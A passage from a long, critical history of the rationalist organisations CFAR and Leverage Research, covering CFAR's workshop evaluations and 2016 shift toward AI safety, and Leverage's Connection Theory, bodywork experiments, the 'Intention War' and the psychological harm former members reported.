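In its early years, CFAR tested classes on volunteers outside its workshops. Teaching a draft to a few people lets an instructor see where they get confused and revise the class before teaching it to paying participants. Instructors can learn with little effort whether a class makes sense this way, but even a volunteer who follows the steps perfectly may never use them again.

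A former employee who worked full-time at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 recalled that this kind of testing had become less common by then. Staff spent most of their time running programmes and teaching existing classes. New material often came from the workshops themselves. For example, a colleague who had taken on most of the follow-up calls wrote classes to cover what alumni still seemed to lack. Managers hoped that smoother operations would free time for research, but the employee doubted it and later thought this doubt had been justified.

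CFAR tried to make room for research by dividing its staff into one team for operations and another, called Labs, for studying how rationality works. It announced the division in its review of 2015, where it also conceded that improving a workshop and understanding rationality did not always help each other.

CFAR's website, meanwhile, said the organisation was breaking new ground by studying the long-term effects of rationality training in randomised trials. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that CFAR had not published any such trials, a CFAR representative agreed that it should not be making the claim. The representative added that in 2014 CFAR had relied on crude surveys of what people felt they had learned and on its staff's impressions.

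CFAR ran one randomised trial in the summer of 2012. It admitted some applicants at random, then surveyed those who attended and those who did not, before the workshop and about a year afterwards. Keys reports that participants gained in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they could handle whatever problems they met. He also warned that the trial was small and measured many outcomes, so some of them might have improved by chance. He later told LessWrong readers that CFAR had not published the full results because it didn't find them very informative, and that this was a mistake. A reader who had been in another comparison group that year said that CFAR's failure to publish made them trust its next study less.

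The 2012 study also included an interview, the nearest thing CFAR had to a test of reasoning. Before the workshop, participants discussed intellectual topics and staff scored how well they thought. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR never repeated the interview afterwards.

### The 2015 study

For the larger study, Keys surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, once about a week before they came and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first questionnaire, 135 (69%) completed the second. Their average age was just under 27. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

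The table shows some of the results. The effect size, *d*, is the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

| What the survey measured | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Feeling that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
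| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
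| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two largest changes are the least trustworthy because they come from questions that CFAR wrote itself, about things it taught people to value. Someone who has spent a weekend learning to plan for obstacles knows the good answer to a survey question about how often they do it. Keys advised readers to put less weight on those two results for this reason. The rise in conscientiousness is more impressive because it was measured with a standard personality questionnaire, and people of this age normally gain only about 0.03 a year.

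People who had gained nothing might not have answered the second survey. If the third who didn't answer had not changed at all, every effect would shrink to 69% of its size, and the gain in conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to about 0.17. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic. When he followed up with people from the last two workshops until 88% of them had replied, their average improvement matched that of the whole sample.

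He had more trouble ruling out the possibility that people sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly and would have recovered anyway. He asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their answers averaged close to neutral, and all five stressed that they were guessing. He also found that people who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than people who answered after six. That is evidence against slow, steady growth, but it doesn't rule out recovery from a bad patch, which could easily end within six months. Readers on LessWrong suggested a comparison with people who had wanted to come but could not, which would have been cheaper than a randomised trial and would have helped with this problem.

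Even if the workshop caused every change in the table, the study could not show that it made anyone a better researcher. Keys wrote that the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their effect on the world. The survey included questions on four common errors of reasoning, but participants showed no detectable bias on three of them even before the workshop, so the survey could not measure a reduction. It tested the fourth with a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

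Participants reported acquiring a useful technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before, but neither their hours nor their income had changed. An earlier survey of LessWrong readers had found a similar difference between people who had attended CFAR workshops and people who had not. Keys, writing as Dan from CFAR, analysed that survey and found that people with friends in the community also reported greater benefits, so some of what people gained from a workshop may have come from meeting others there.

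### Counting changes of career

CFAR then began to measure something closer to its purpose by asking alumni about their careers in May 2016. From the answers, staff judged whether each person's present path seemed likely to do a lot of good, whether it was much better than their old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong post, reports that 18% of the workshop participants surveyed met all three conditions. CFAR called this an "increase in expected impact".

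The post's author objected that people were reconstructing a story about their own past, and suggested before-and-after tests of personality and abstract reasoning instead. Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting standard measures but found that they did little to improve its teaching. Results arrived months late, one workshop was too small a sample to distinguish real change from noise, and no measure could separate the effect of the class on trigger-action plans from the effect of the other four days. Another reader noted that almost every attempt to improve abstract reasoning through training has failed.

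Better statistics could not fix one fault in the career count. The count included people whom CFAR had merely talked into a new career that its staff approved of, and left out people who learned to think more clearly but kept ordinary jobs.

### The new mission

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced a change of purpose in a LessWrong post, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR argued that work on AI safety was held back less by a shortage of supporters than by how well people could think, alone and together. It would therefore concentrate on improving the thinking of "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". It wanted to reach researchers and students in AI, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to work out how to think well about a subject as confusing as AI safety.

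This turned the self-improvement norm into an organisation's strategy, which the announcement summed up as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures how far a forecast misses. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, so, as one reader pointed out, a good forecaster wants to reduce the score.

The most serious objection came from a donor who expected to stop giving, in a comment under a second post that Salamon published on 12 December. The donor argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk mattered most, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to find and teach only methods of reasoning that led to the same view. Feedback would also be poor, because only an expert can say whether AI risk is falling, whereas anyone can check the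 Earth's average temperature. An expert whom CFAR had trained might be slow to accuse it of failing. The donor objected to making special classes for AI researchers the whole mission, but not to offering them.

A participant in that year's May workshop worried for a more practical reason, having been willing to come because CFAR at least appeared to be separate from MIRI, whose views on AI they doubted. Other readers proposed two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for AI. Salamon thought there was too little money and too few staff for a second organisation, but said that Julia Galef, a CFAR co-founder, was starting a small project under CFAR's auspices that would take no position on AI.

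Salamon wrote that second post for supporters who wanted CFAR to remain neutral between causes. She promised that CFAR would give people all the information they would want, even where the staff thought it might lead them to the wrong conclusion, and would avoid any method that worked less well once people knew how it worked. CFAR had already said in the first announcement that the general workshops would continue, partly because they brought in revenue. Salamon also admitted that she had handled the matter badly in the past, especially with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning and denied any deviousness.

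Other defenders argued that people could plan together more easily if they all knew one another to be committed to AI safety. One also thought that AI researchers needed the training because admitting the danger would mean admitting that perhaps they shouldn't be doing their jobs. Someone replied that a safety researcher has just as strong a motive to believe in the danger, because without it he would be "a nobody working on a non-problem".

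Salamon's promises covered what instructors would tell their students, but the donor's complaint was about which methods the staff would think of in the first place. Good intentions do little to prevent bias there. The handbook is somewhat reassuring, because Sabien wrote it in the year of the announcement and it has barely changed since, according to the introduction to the LessWrong edition, Sabien's *CFAR Handbook*. Its main techniques therefore owe little to the new mission. But many of the staff had cared about AI risk long before December 2016, so any bias could have been there from the start.

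### The summer fellows

By then CFAR had already run its most successful programme for AI safety, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which brought prospective researchers together from 7 to 26 July 2015. MIRI paid for it. The following year Open Philanthropy, a major funder of both organisations, wrote that it had seen only limited improvement at CFAR over two years. It named the programme as a possible exception, because the programme had apparently been fairly good at finding staff for MIRI.

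One of those recruits was Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics who had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems. He told CFAR that the programme put him among people who got him excited about working at MIRI. He finished his doctorate in five months and joined in December 2015. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. Garrabrant was mainly responsible for logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that Soares regarded as MIRI's most important result in five years. Another fellow, the logician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had assumed he needed several more years of study before he could contribute, but came away thinking he did not have to wait for permission.

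CFAR published these accounts in January 2017, along with others from people who had attended ordinary workshops. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Taylor had planned to work at Google until a workshop in January 2015, where she spent much of her time thinking about her career choice. She thought she would probably have joined MIRI anyway, but put the chance that she would not have at between 10% and 50%.

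The only evidence about research ability comes from the same accounts, and all of it is personal judgement. Taylor estimated that CFAR had made her 15 to 20% more productive. Her estimate deserves some weight because she later became one of the best-known critics of the circle around MIRI and CFAR. Garrabrant said that internal double crux had given him a new way to think about a research question. Soares guessed that 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output came from improvements his staff owed to CFAR. MIRI then had six research fellows, so the gain would equal roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of one fellow's work.

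By that reckoning, finding Garrabrant was worth more to MIRI than everything CFAR had done to improve MIRI's existing researchers. The figures are rough, and CFAR chose whom to include. Still, they come from people well disposed to CFAR, and they suggest that its workshops did more to change where people worked than to improve how well they thought. The Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group, is a similar case. Four of its five founders had attended CFAR workshops, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in its founding because, he said, meeting so many talented idealists had made him confident that the founders could succeed.

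The three-week summer programme had drawbacks that the four-day workshops apparently did not. In 2019 Salamon told LessWrong readers that the programme had produced some excellent research staff, and also "most of our least stable people". She had come to think that spending too much of a year at workshops was very hard on a person. In her view, a workshop changes how people think and act, and they then need plenty of ordinary work to test the changes and feel like themselves again. People get this as soon as they go home from a four-day workshop, but if they stay for weeks they keep changing without it. She thought that staff who spent a year or two at CFAR ran a similar risk. She had not foreseen this in 2013, when she guessed that many of them would become more capable and move on.

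Salamon gave no numbers, and the harm she described may have another explanation, since a summer programme for people who are passionate about preventing human extinction may attract some who were already unstable. But she had every reason to think well of the programme, and her account fits what is known about the techniques, which people can judge only by returning to normal life and seeing what happens. Her account also weakens the case for continuous self-improvement, since she thought even useful changes need long intervals between them. CFAR planned rest days and sabbatical months for its staff, and intended to try replacing the summer programme with repeated shorter workshops. The pandemic halted its workshops in 2020, and CFAR (2025) dates its return to the middle of 2025.

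## 2011–2019: Leverage Research, where self-improvement was part of the job

CFAR's workshops lasted four and a half days, but at Leverage Research psychological self-improvement was a large part of many members' paid work. Perhaps half the members lived in the building where they did this work, an apartment block beside Lake Merritt in Oakland.

Geoff Anders had planned something like this since his teens. He would first answer the questions of philosophy, then learn how individual minds work, and then use that to understand groups and whole societies. He showed Laurenson a chart of the plan, with about ten linked boxes leading from "Answer all philosophical questions" to "Improve the world as much as possible". Stories of Lenin and Gandhi had inspired him, but most revolutions were bloody and some failed, so he wanted to understand the world before trying to change it.

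His pitch to funders followed from the plan. If a poor understanding of people was the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems, psychology had to come before any particular cause, and members could choose their own causes. Nevin Freeman used to tell recruits they might work on ageing, factory farming, the decline of modern society or AI, but most members ruled out AI research early.

Self-improvement therefore had a different role at Leverage than at MIRI. MIRI researchers who worked on their own minds hoped to do better mathematics, and could in principle stop once the mathematics was going well. Leverage also studied the mind itself, so working on a colleague's shyness counted as research whether or not it helped with anything else.

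### Connection Theory

Anders drafted Connection Theory while he was finishing his doctorate. He proposed that people have a few basic goals and that whatever they do makes sense as a way of reaching those goals, given what they believe. Anyone who wants to get rid of a bad habit should therefore look for the beliefs that make it seem useful, and change those. Anders restated the theory as six rules in Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024). Four of them matter most for understanding the techniques:

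- Beliefs change so as to explain what a person senses, in a way that fits neatly with nearby beliefs, and only where the person is paying attention.
- A person always believes that their basic goals will be achieved.
- Basic goals do not change.
- People act in accordance with what they believe will happen.

The second rule implies that people may hold on to a false belief because without it they would have to conclude that a basic goal is out of reach. They will not give up the belief in response to evidence until they can see another way to reach the goal. Charting was a method for finding out which goal a habit served, so that the person could look for another way to reach it.

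Suppose someone crosses the street to avoid strangers. A helper asks what is good about that, and the person says that nobody stares. The helper asks what is good about nobody staring, and continues until the person names something they want for its own sake, such as acceptance. Each answer goes into a white box, with an arrow to the next. The helper then asks about the person's abilities, such as whether they can walk past a stranger without alarming them. If the person believes they can't, that belief goes into a grey box. Leverage's researchers thought these beliefs explained a great deal, since someone who believes they can't get what they want directly will try to get it indirectly. Next, the helper offers evidence against the belief. If the person stops believing it, they should no longer have a reason to cross the street.

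Freeman worked with a colleague on his unease around strangers. They decided that his beliefs about creepiness were irrational and talked them over until he felt them change, which he remembered as "waves of tingliness and relaxation".

A complete chart was far larger than one chain, with between 150 and 950 boxes. Making one took about 40 hours at first, but researchers got this down to a few hours with practice.

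Charting works only if the answers are true, and people often say things they think they ought to believe. Leverage used belief reporting to address this problem. While intending to tell the truth, the person says a sentence aloud, such as "Strangers find me creepy", and often its opposite as well. The helper counts the belief as present if the words come smoothly and feel right, and as absent if the person hesitates, shrugs or feels inner resistance. The person repeats the sentence after the conversation to test whether the belief has changed, and the helper can then check whether the habit changes too.

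### How good the evidence was

Anders's first success was with himself. For at least two years before January 2009, he had spent one to three hours a day reading news sites when he should have been working. His chart suggested that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that didn't interfere with his other goals. He found one and stopped. Anders reported this himself on LessWrong and conceded that willpower alone would also explain it. He also credited the theory with enabling him to work more than thirteen hours a day for over two years, and expected others at Leverage to manage the same.

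Therapists have long known that an unwanted habit may bring some hidden benefit, and CFAR's goal factoring uses the same idea. Connection Theory needed evidence for what it added to this idea, above all the claim that its rules hold without exception. When LessWrong readers asked Anders what the theory predicted about people in general, he replied that he could derive predictions only from a particular person's chart. In his example, a man sometimes plays video games without trying to get better at them. The man's chart implies that he will stop playing this way if he comes to believe that he reliably has the ability to be cool. If he reported that belief and went on playing aimlessly, the theory would be false.

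That would be a fair test if belief reports did not depend on who collected them, but Leverage Research later acknowledged that investigators could sometimes change a person's belief reports merely by changing their own intentions. The distinction between beliefs and endorsements also makes the second rule hard to refute. If a despairing person says they will never get what they want, that seems to refute the rule, but a researcher can always decide that the person only endorses the statement and does not believe it.

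In Leverage's early years, Anders told readers that he thought the theory was false and cared only whether it was useful. In his 2024 summary, he wrote that the researchers had found no violations of the rules, and that anyone who repeats the work will find that apparent counterexamples are not real ones. He had reworded the rules by then, but this is still an odd record for a theory he once thought false, and it suggests that the researchers had too many ways to explain away a failure. He did not offer the old data as proof, and asked others to try the methods themselves.

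The reported benefits do not depend on the theory being true. One researcher had suffered from cluster headaches since she was seven. In 2016 colleagues helped her chart her beliefs about a nerve at the back of the head, and in 2024 she told Laurenson that she no longer lost days to the pain. Cluster headaches can disappear for long periods without treatment, though eight years is a long time. Other members used charting to raise their scores at Super Hexagon, a computer game that requires very fast reactions. Practice would also raise their scores, so the result is hard to interpret without a comparison to people who played just as much but did no charting.

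### What joining committed people to

In 2016, recruits including James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, heard the handbook's warning that self-improvement could be painful. The recruiter then listed the techniques' apparent side effects, which included twitching, shaking, sexual arousal, nightmares, paranoia and severe depression.

Leverage was honest to give this warning, and many spiritual retreats and self-help courses ask people to sign something similar. But a clinic that knew its treatment could cause paranoia would also decide beforehand who should not have it and when to stop. Few of Leverage's researchers had any training in psychology or therapy. The warning also made it easier to regard distress as normal. When Dama moved into the building in 2017, he sometimes heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls, and people assured him that these were standard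 outcomes of the psychology programme.

Dama had come for a start-up incubator in which he hoped to make commercial use of his physics. The incubator soon fell apart, and he began working full-time in the psychology programme, which he thought would be temporary.

Two anonymous accounts contradict each other about whether staff could decline the sessions. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* says Leverage expected paid members to have sessions with a supervising trainer and to train other members. A former employee who posts as prevlev anon replied that this was untrue. According to the employee, training was optional, those who wanted it could choose their trainer, and trainers did not manage anyone, assess performance or decide on pay. The employee also reported changing trainers several times over the years, avoiding some altogether, and opting out of training and group experiments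 without trouble.

The employee's account deserves considerable weight because the employee was at Leverage and the writer of the critical post was not. But the employee made an exception for two small training groups, whose members did normally train one another, and had not belonged to either. The critic may have had friends in those groups. If so, self-improvement was encouraged across most of Leverage and expected in the teams that worked on it, and Dama's case shows how someone could end up in such a team without applying to it.

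Some people also had more to lose by refusing than others did. Laurenson found that many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and that members from abroad depended on their jobs for their visas.

### Ten masters in three years

Leverage had taken money from Silicon Valley investors, and a philosophical research programme had little to give them in return. Anders knew that such investors believe a company's success depends on talent. In 2015 he and his colleagues created Paradigm Academy, Leverage's for-profit sister company, to find what he called a "training formula" for excellence. Trainees would pay with a share of their later income. Freeman recalled that the question behind it was how Elon Musk could run several ambitious companies at once when most founders couldn't get a dull software business going. The group attributed this to his personality and discussed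 how to give people his abilities without his faults.

At a 2017 fundraising meeting for Paradigm, Anders promised Peter Thiel that within three years he and his colleagues would find ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline, or create them with Leverage's techniques. Thiel declined to comment on Laurenson's article.

The promise set a deadline, but nobody had defined the result. Four men at Leverage already had the title: Anders himself, the sociologist Samo Burja, a man who had developed his own school of meditation, and a visiting teacher of bodywork. One former member told Laurenson that the title gave its holders a halo, so colleagues overlooked their character and ethics. She found that it also made them hard to criticise. If people could not safely tell a master that he was wrong, they had no good way to check whether he deserved the title.

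### Manager and therapist

The critical post describes the trainer's job as "manager + therapist". The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to avoid a second relationship with a client, such as managing them, if it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's judgement or expose the client to exploitation or harm. It allows harmless overlaps, such as a small-town therapist buying bread from a client. The code is stricter about training programmes that require students to have therapy. Students must be free to choose a therapist unconnected with the programme, and nobody likely to grade them may provide the therapy.

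An employee whose therapist also assesses their work may hide that they are afraid of failing or no longer believe in the work, which makes the therapy useless. They may also claim more progress than they have made. At Leverage, such claims could also enter the research as data.

The code did not bind Leverage, whose researchers were not licensed therapists and did not advertise themselves as therapists. By prevlev anon's account, Leverage avoided the worst of the conflict because trainers had no power over pay and could not pass on what they learned in sessions. The employee also saw a counsellor outside Leverage and felt free to discuss the work with them. But trainers were still colleagues, and often neighbours or friends. Cathleen, who ran much of Leverage's operations and has defended it in public, wrote that people close to her came to think badly of her without telling her why, and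 that her trainers sometimes hinted at unflattering conclusions about her mind but never spelled them out. Because she defends Leverage, her account is good evidence that what trainers learned could affect a person's standing even if no manager saw it.

The critical post says its writer knew of three women with whom Anders had been romantically involved over ten years as head of the organisation. The writer had no reason to think the relationships were non-consensual and called them questionable management rather than clear harm. The former employee replied that one of the women had been with Anders before she applied, that the hiring committee knew this, and that she had not considered herself his subordinate.

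In April 2018 an employee in a relationship with Anders learned that he had also begun a secret romance with a colleague he practised bodywork with. Anders told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done" and that he had reasoned much less well in that period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments. Many members believed his romantic choices affected who received the organisation's resources. The psychologists' code forbids sex with a current therapy client, even if the client wants it. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan classed what Leverage became as workplace harassment with a New Age character.

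### From talking to touching

In 2015 a funder with esoteric interests introduced some Leverage members to Anna-Lisa Adelberg, who ran an energy healing school called the Luminous Awareness Institute. Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories before joining, expected "complete hippie nonsense". He told Laurenson that Adelberg waved her hands around him until he shook and fell into a kind of trance, and that when he came out of it, colleagues he thought of as unemotional were weeping. Several of them enrolled in her two-year course, which cost about $10,000 per person. Leverage or a funder paid the fee for some of them.

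Alterman was more willing to take this seriously because of a conversation with Anders the year before. Anders had asked him to imagine swallowing a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes. If a second pill did the same, would he need a controlled trial to know the pills worked? Alterman and others concluded that someone who looks for very large effects can find important things that cautious scientists miss.

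The argument holds for levitation, which needs no trial because people never float spontaneously. But people do shake, weep and feel better spontaneously, and much more readily in a group where everyone expects it, so a trial is needed to tell whether those results would have happened anyway.

Bodywork also seemed to solve a problem in the research. From about 2016, members trying to examine their own minds kept reaching areas where their attention slid away. Some called the boundary "the partition", after the divisions of a hard drive, and touch appeared to get past it. In 2017 the same funder sent them a second teacher, whom Laurenson calls David and who did not respond to her requests for comment. One former member remembers him claiming that he could heal or cause cancer with a touch. Leverage made him a visiting lecturer. Emily Crotteau, who had joined in 2015 after studying mathematics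 and biology, developed a method in which a colleague charted someone while she touched the person and tried to sense beliefs they weren't aware of.

prevlev anon counted six kinds of bodywork at Leverage, some of them quite ordinary, such as massage and the Alexander technique for improving posture. The touching the employee saw or heard of was slight and consensual. Several researchers thought the whole subject overblown, and the group argued about it a good deal.

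Some practitioners came to believe they could read another person's attention and beliefs through touch, and later from across a room. Leverage Research explained this as very rich non-verbal communication that people normally ignore. When two readers disagreed, they looked for a fixed idea in one reader's mind that might be distorting the result, and tried to remove it. Their readings then became more alike, but this does not show that the readings were accurate, because people who keep adjusting themselves until they agree will agree whether or not they are right.

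Anders recalled laying his hand on someone and vividly picturing a warehouse with packages moving along conveyor belts. Crotteau and a colleague exclaimed that they had found the warehouse too. This would be stronger evidence if each of them had written down the image before hearing about the others'. Freeman proposed a simpler check, asking the readers to stand on one side of a wall and tell him whether there was anyone on the other side. Someone who only guessed would get all ten of ten such questions right about once in a thousand attempts, so an afternoon of testing would have been informative. Colleagues brought him examples instead, and he could always think of another way they might have got the information. Freeman still believes that they were investigating something real.

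### Crotteau's list

Crotteau began having headaches and crippling anxiety after sessions. Members said they were "taken out" when they could not do their normal work after a session, and called it an "emergency" when someone was screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help.

On 4 July 2018 she called a meeting about safety. According to Laurenson, she had listed the harms she had seen in people who received bodywork: bad headaches, fever, nausea, fear, feeling overwhelmed and an inability to be around others. Practitioners also had headaches, nausea, exhaustion and what she called "metaphysical unease". Colleagues at the meeting added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes, an aversion to touch and persistent unpleasant images. Crotteau was horrified and recommended slowing the research down.

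Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. She says he suggested that she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment, while he says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. The two explanations are compatible, and he did not dispute the list in either. Laurenson adds a financial motive, since bodywork impressed funders quickly and the promise of ten masters was already a year old.

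A list drawn up at a meeting cannot show that bodywork caused every rash. The recruiters' handbook had presented severe side effects as something people had to accept to improve themselves. When a member counted the side effects and asked for caution, the head of the organisation treated her as an obstacle. Crotteau thought about leaving but stayed because she expected things to get very bad and did not want to abandon her colleagues. Several others told Laurenson that they too had exhausted themselves and done things they thought psychologically dangerous, because they cared about one another and wanted to keep the organisation going.

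Leverage kept hiring, although Crotteau, who had once led recruitment, suggested stopping. On 16 August new and old employees met to discuss whether their research now involved "magic", and Crotteau cried.

### The fear of contagion

Members had begun to use the name "intention objects" for things they saw in their mind's eye that seemed to have a will of their own. Some called them demons. By late 2018, members of at least two subgroups had concluded that certain objects were contagious. People remember the following months as the Intention War.

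Tee Barnett, who joined that year, belonged for a time to the same subgroup as Zoe Curzi, later Leverage's best-known critic. His colleagues told him that he was unknowingly passing objects to them like germs. The group cleansed itself by meditating together for ten or fifteen minutes, which he found surprisingly helpful. Then they asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup, in one of the few clear refusals on record. Because refusing meant losing his place, the norm there counts as "expected".

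Dama, who had some experience modelling diseases, worked with colleagues on a model in which a mental image spreads like a virus. Late in 2018 he brought together representatives of the main subgroups to share reports. They decided that contagion exploited particular emotional weaknesses, and that people could become immune by working on those weaknesses beforehand. Some members spent months searching for these weaknesses in themselves and each other.

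This changed the reason for self-improvement. Members had worked on themselves to achieve more, and people can live with falling short of their ambitions. Now a flaw someone had missed might also infect their friends, and nobody could show that they were free of objects. Crotteau recalled that three women came to her with similar nightmares in which someone resembling a member of the group sexually attacked them. She and her colleagues thought the member's unconscious behaviour might be the cause, and tried to talk to the member about it. If the member denied it, colleagues could always ask them to look deeper. Crotteau and her colleagues wondered at the time whether it was fair to keep asking.

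Ordinary causes could explain much of this. Members lived together, dated one another, acted as one another's therapists and competed for money and status. Frightened people in that situation will watch themselves for symptoms and find some. Whatever the cause, Dama's nightmares and catatonic episodes returned in 2018 after years without them. Introspection also brought up fragmentary memories of possible childhood abuse, which he knew he could not rely on, and he became too frightened to drive. Leverage conceded in 2022 that its research on intention had harmed some people psychologically and physically and had greatly increased tension in the group.

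Anders ended the project on 30 June 2019, after talking to one of the psychology leaders, who seemed miserable and worn out. He called everyone to the room where photographs on a wall showed who worked with whom, told them the project no longer fulfilled its function, and took the photographs down in tears. Crotteau thought at first that he was announcing a reorganisation. Some subgroups kept using the building until the lease ended in early 2020.

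### How former members remember it

The former employee who disputed the claims about training also disputed much of the rest of the critical post. The table lists the other main disagreements.

| Subject | The anonymous critic | The former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage's aim | To take over American or world government, so that humanity would coordinate better | To improve the world through social science and training |
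| Other organisations | Members believed that only Leverage had a plan that could work | Admired MIRI and gave money to other charities |
| Anders | Many members thought him one of the best theorists in the world | Felt no pressure to think so, and dealt mostly with a team leader |
| Secrecy | Members agreed to publish almost nothing, and one was reprimanded for starting a blog | The agreement allowed personal blogs and was looser than those at ordinary companies |
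| Effects of the techniques | Charting helped some people greatly, but some who did a lot of it felt fragmented and found this hard to reverse | Lasting relief from social anxiety and no fragmentation, but "no magic self-improvement sauce" |

The critic reported what a circle of friends took for granted, and the employee reported one person's experience, which can refute a claim about every member but not a claim about many. The employee also knew of at least two colleagues with seriously negative experiences, and tended to believe former members who reported harm. The employee complained that outsiders believed only those reports and dismissed people with good memories of Leverage as brainwashed.

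Zoe Curzi published an essay about Leverage in October 2021 that led Jessica Taylor to compare the organisation with MIRI. In passages that Laurenson quotes, Curzi described many months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She wrote that she prayed for hours most nights to rid herself of demons she felt she had picked up from colleagues, adding, "If this sounds insane, it's because it was". She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

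Anders publicly apologised to her within days. He called the essay "basically honest" and said that something really bad had happened to her and that it was in some way his fault. He mainly blamed his own arrogance, which he wrote had led the group to dismiss useful advice from ordinary sources and to shut out the society that might have kept its ideas in check.

Some of Curzi's former colleagues accept that she suffered but dispute details of her account. They admit that members used the word "séance" but think she misrepresented what it referred to. One person from her working group told Laurenson that many details in Curzi's account were "diametrically opposed" to what they felt had happened. Curzi declined to comment on Laurenson's article.

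Curzi's most serious factual claim was that at least one person had a full "psychic break", by which she probably meant a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person she thought Curzi most likely meant, who denied it and said they had talked strangely because everyone in the psychology programme did. Their boss remembered them doing their job normally. The person's denial carries weight, but the boss's memory carries less because friends and colleagues often miss psychosis, as a commenter under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* pointed out. The commenter knew of a man who said God was speaking to him through his cereal box, which his friend took as a metaphor.

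Cathleen's long defence, also from 2021, described ordinary working life in a way that even sceptical readers welcomed. She believed that the group had made real progress, and that anyone who studies the mind in depth is likely to come across very strange things. She thought outsiders should have been more curious about why so many capable people put time and money into the project. But donors often back projects that are unlikely to succeed, and little of the psychology was public for anyone to check. She also described overwork and isolation, and wrote that only one other former member had contacted her in the years since to ask how she was.

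Laurenson had by far the best access, including sixteen recorded interviews with Anders, and she let none of the people in the article read it before publication. She was also unusually close to her subject. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she disclosed that she is friends with many former members, who supported her through a painful court case. She had once begun an unpaid project with Anders to help former members tell their stories, though nothing came of it. Crotteau and Barnett, two of her main sources, had recently paid her a small sum for work on a coaching programme. She received a $35,000 grant for the article from a fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of Leverage. She said she had never dealt with him and had been told he does not oversee the grants.

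Her beliefs are also a reason to discount her suggestions that the group had touched on something real. She had a spiritual awakening in 2016 and later perceived for herself what Leverage called intention objects. She withdrew the article from *New York Magazine* because she felt that any version published there would be subtly hostile to Leverage and to a spiritual outlook she shares. Fact-checkers can't confirm what anybody sensed through a hand on someone's back, though they can confirm that Crotteau called a meeting on a certain day. Her friendships with members cast less doubt on the harms she reports, since they gave her reasons to play those harms down. However, her closest friend among the members, Dama, is also one of the people most hurt.

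### The inquiry of 2022

After Curzi's essay, Anders promised to write about the harms of the psychology research and the structure of the organisation. He conducted an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. He concluded that many of the bad experiences came from the challenges of a complex and emotionally intense project with difficult social elements, and from "the challenges inherent to psychological self-improvement".

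Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry hoping that people inside the project would be held to account. They now feel that it "whitewashed" what happened, and several other former members told Laurenson that it had bitterly disappointed them. Crotteau and Dama married in 2024, so they are not independent witnesses, but the wording of the conclusion supports their complaint. If the harm came from challenges inherent in the work, nobody had to answer for it. Yet people had made decisions, such as keeping up the pace after the July 2018 meeting and continuing to hire. Anders had been more direct in his apology to Curzi, where he wrote of his own arrogance. An outsider might have found it easier to write about that arrogance in the report, because Anders was investigating an organisation he had founded and still ran.

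Neither Crotteau nor Dama feels fully recovered. He still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive and has trouble working. He now coaches private clients, as do many others from the psychology programme, and she founded a coaching programme with Barnett.

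## 2015–2019: Self-improvement among staff at MIRI and CFAR

MIRI hired Jessica Taylor in 2015 to do mathematics. It had no psychology programme like Leverage's, but Taylor found much that was familiar in Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage when she read it in 2021. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage and gave the fullest account of how the self-improvement norm worked among MIRI's researchers and the people around CFAR. She had a psychotic break in October 2017, and in *Occupational Infohazards* she answered critics who disagreed with her about its causes. Former colleagues have confirmed some of what she wrote about the norm and rejected other parts.

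### "Actually trying"

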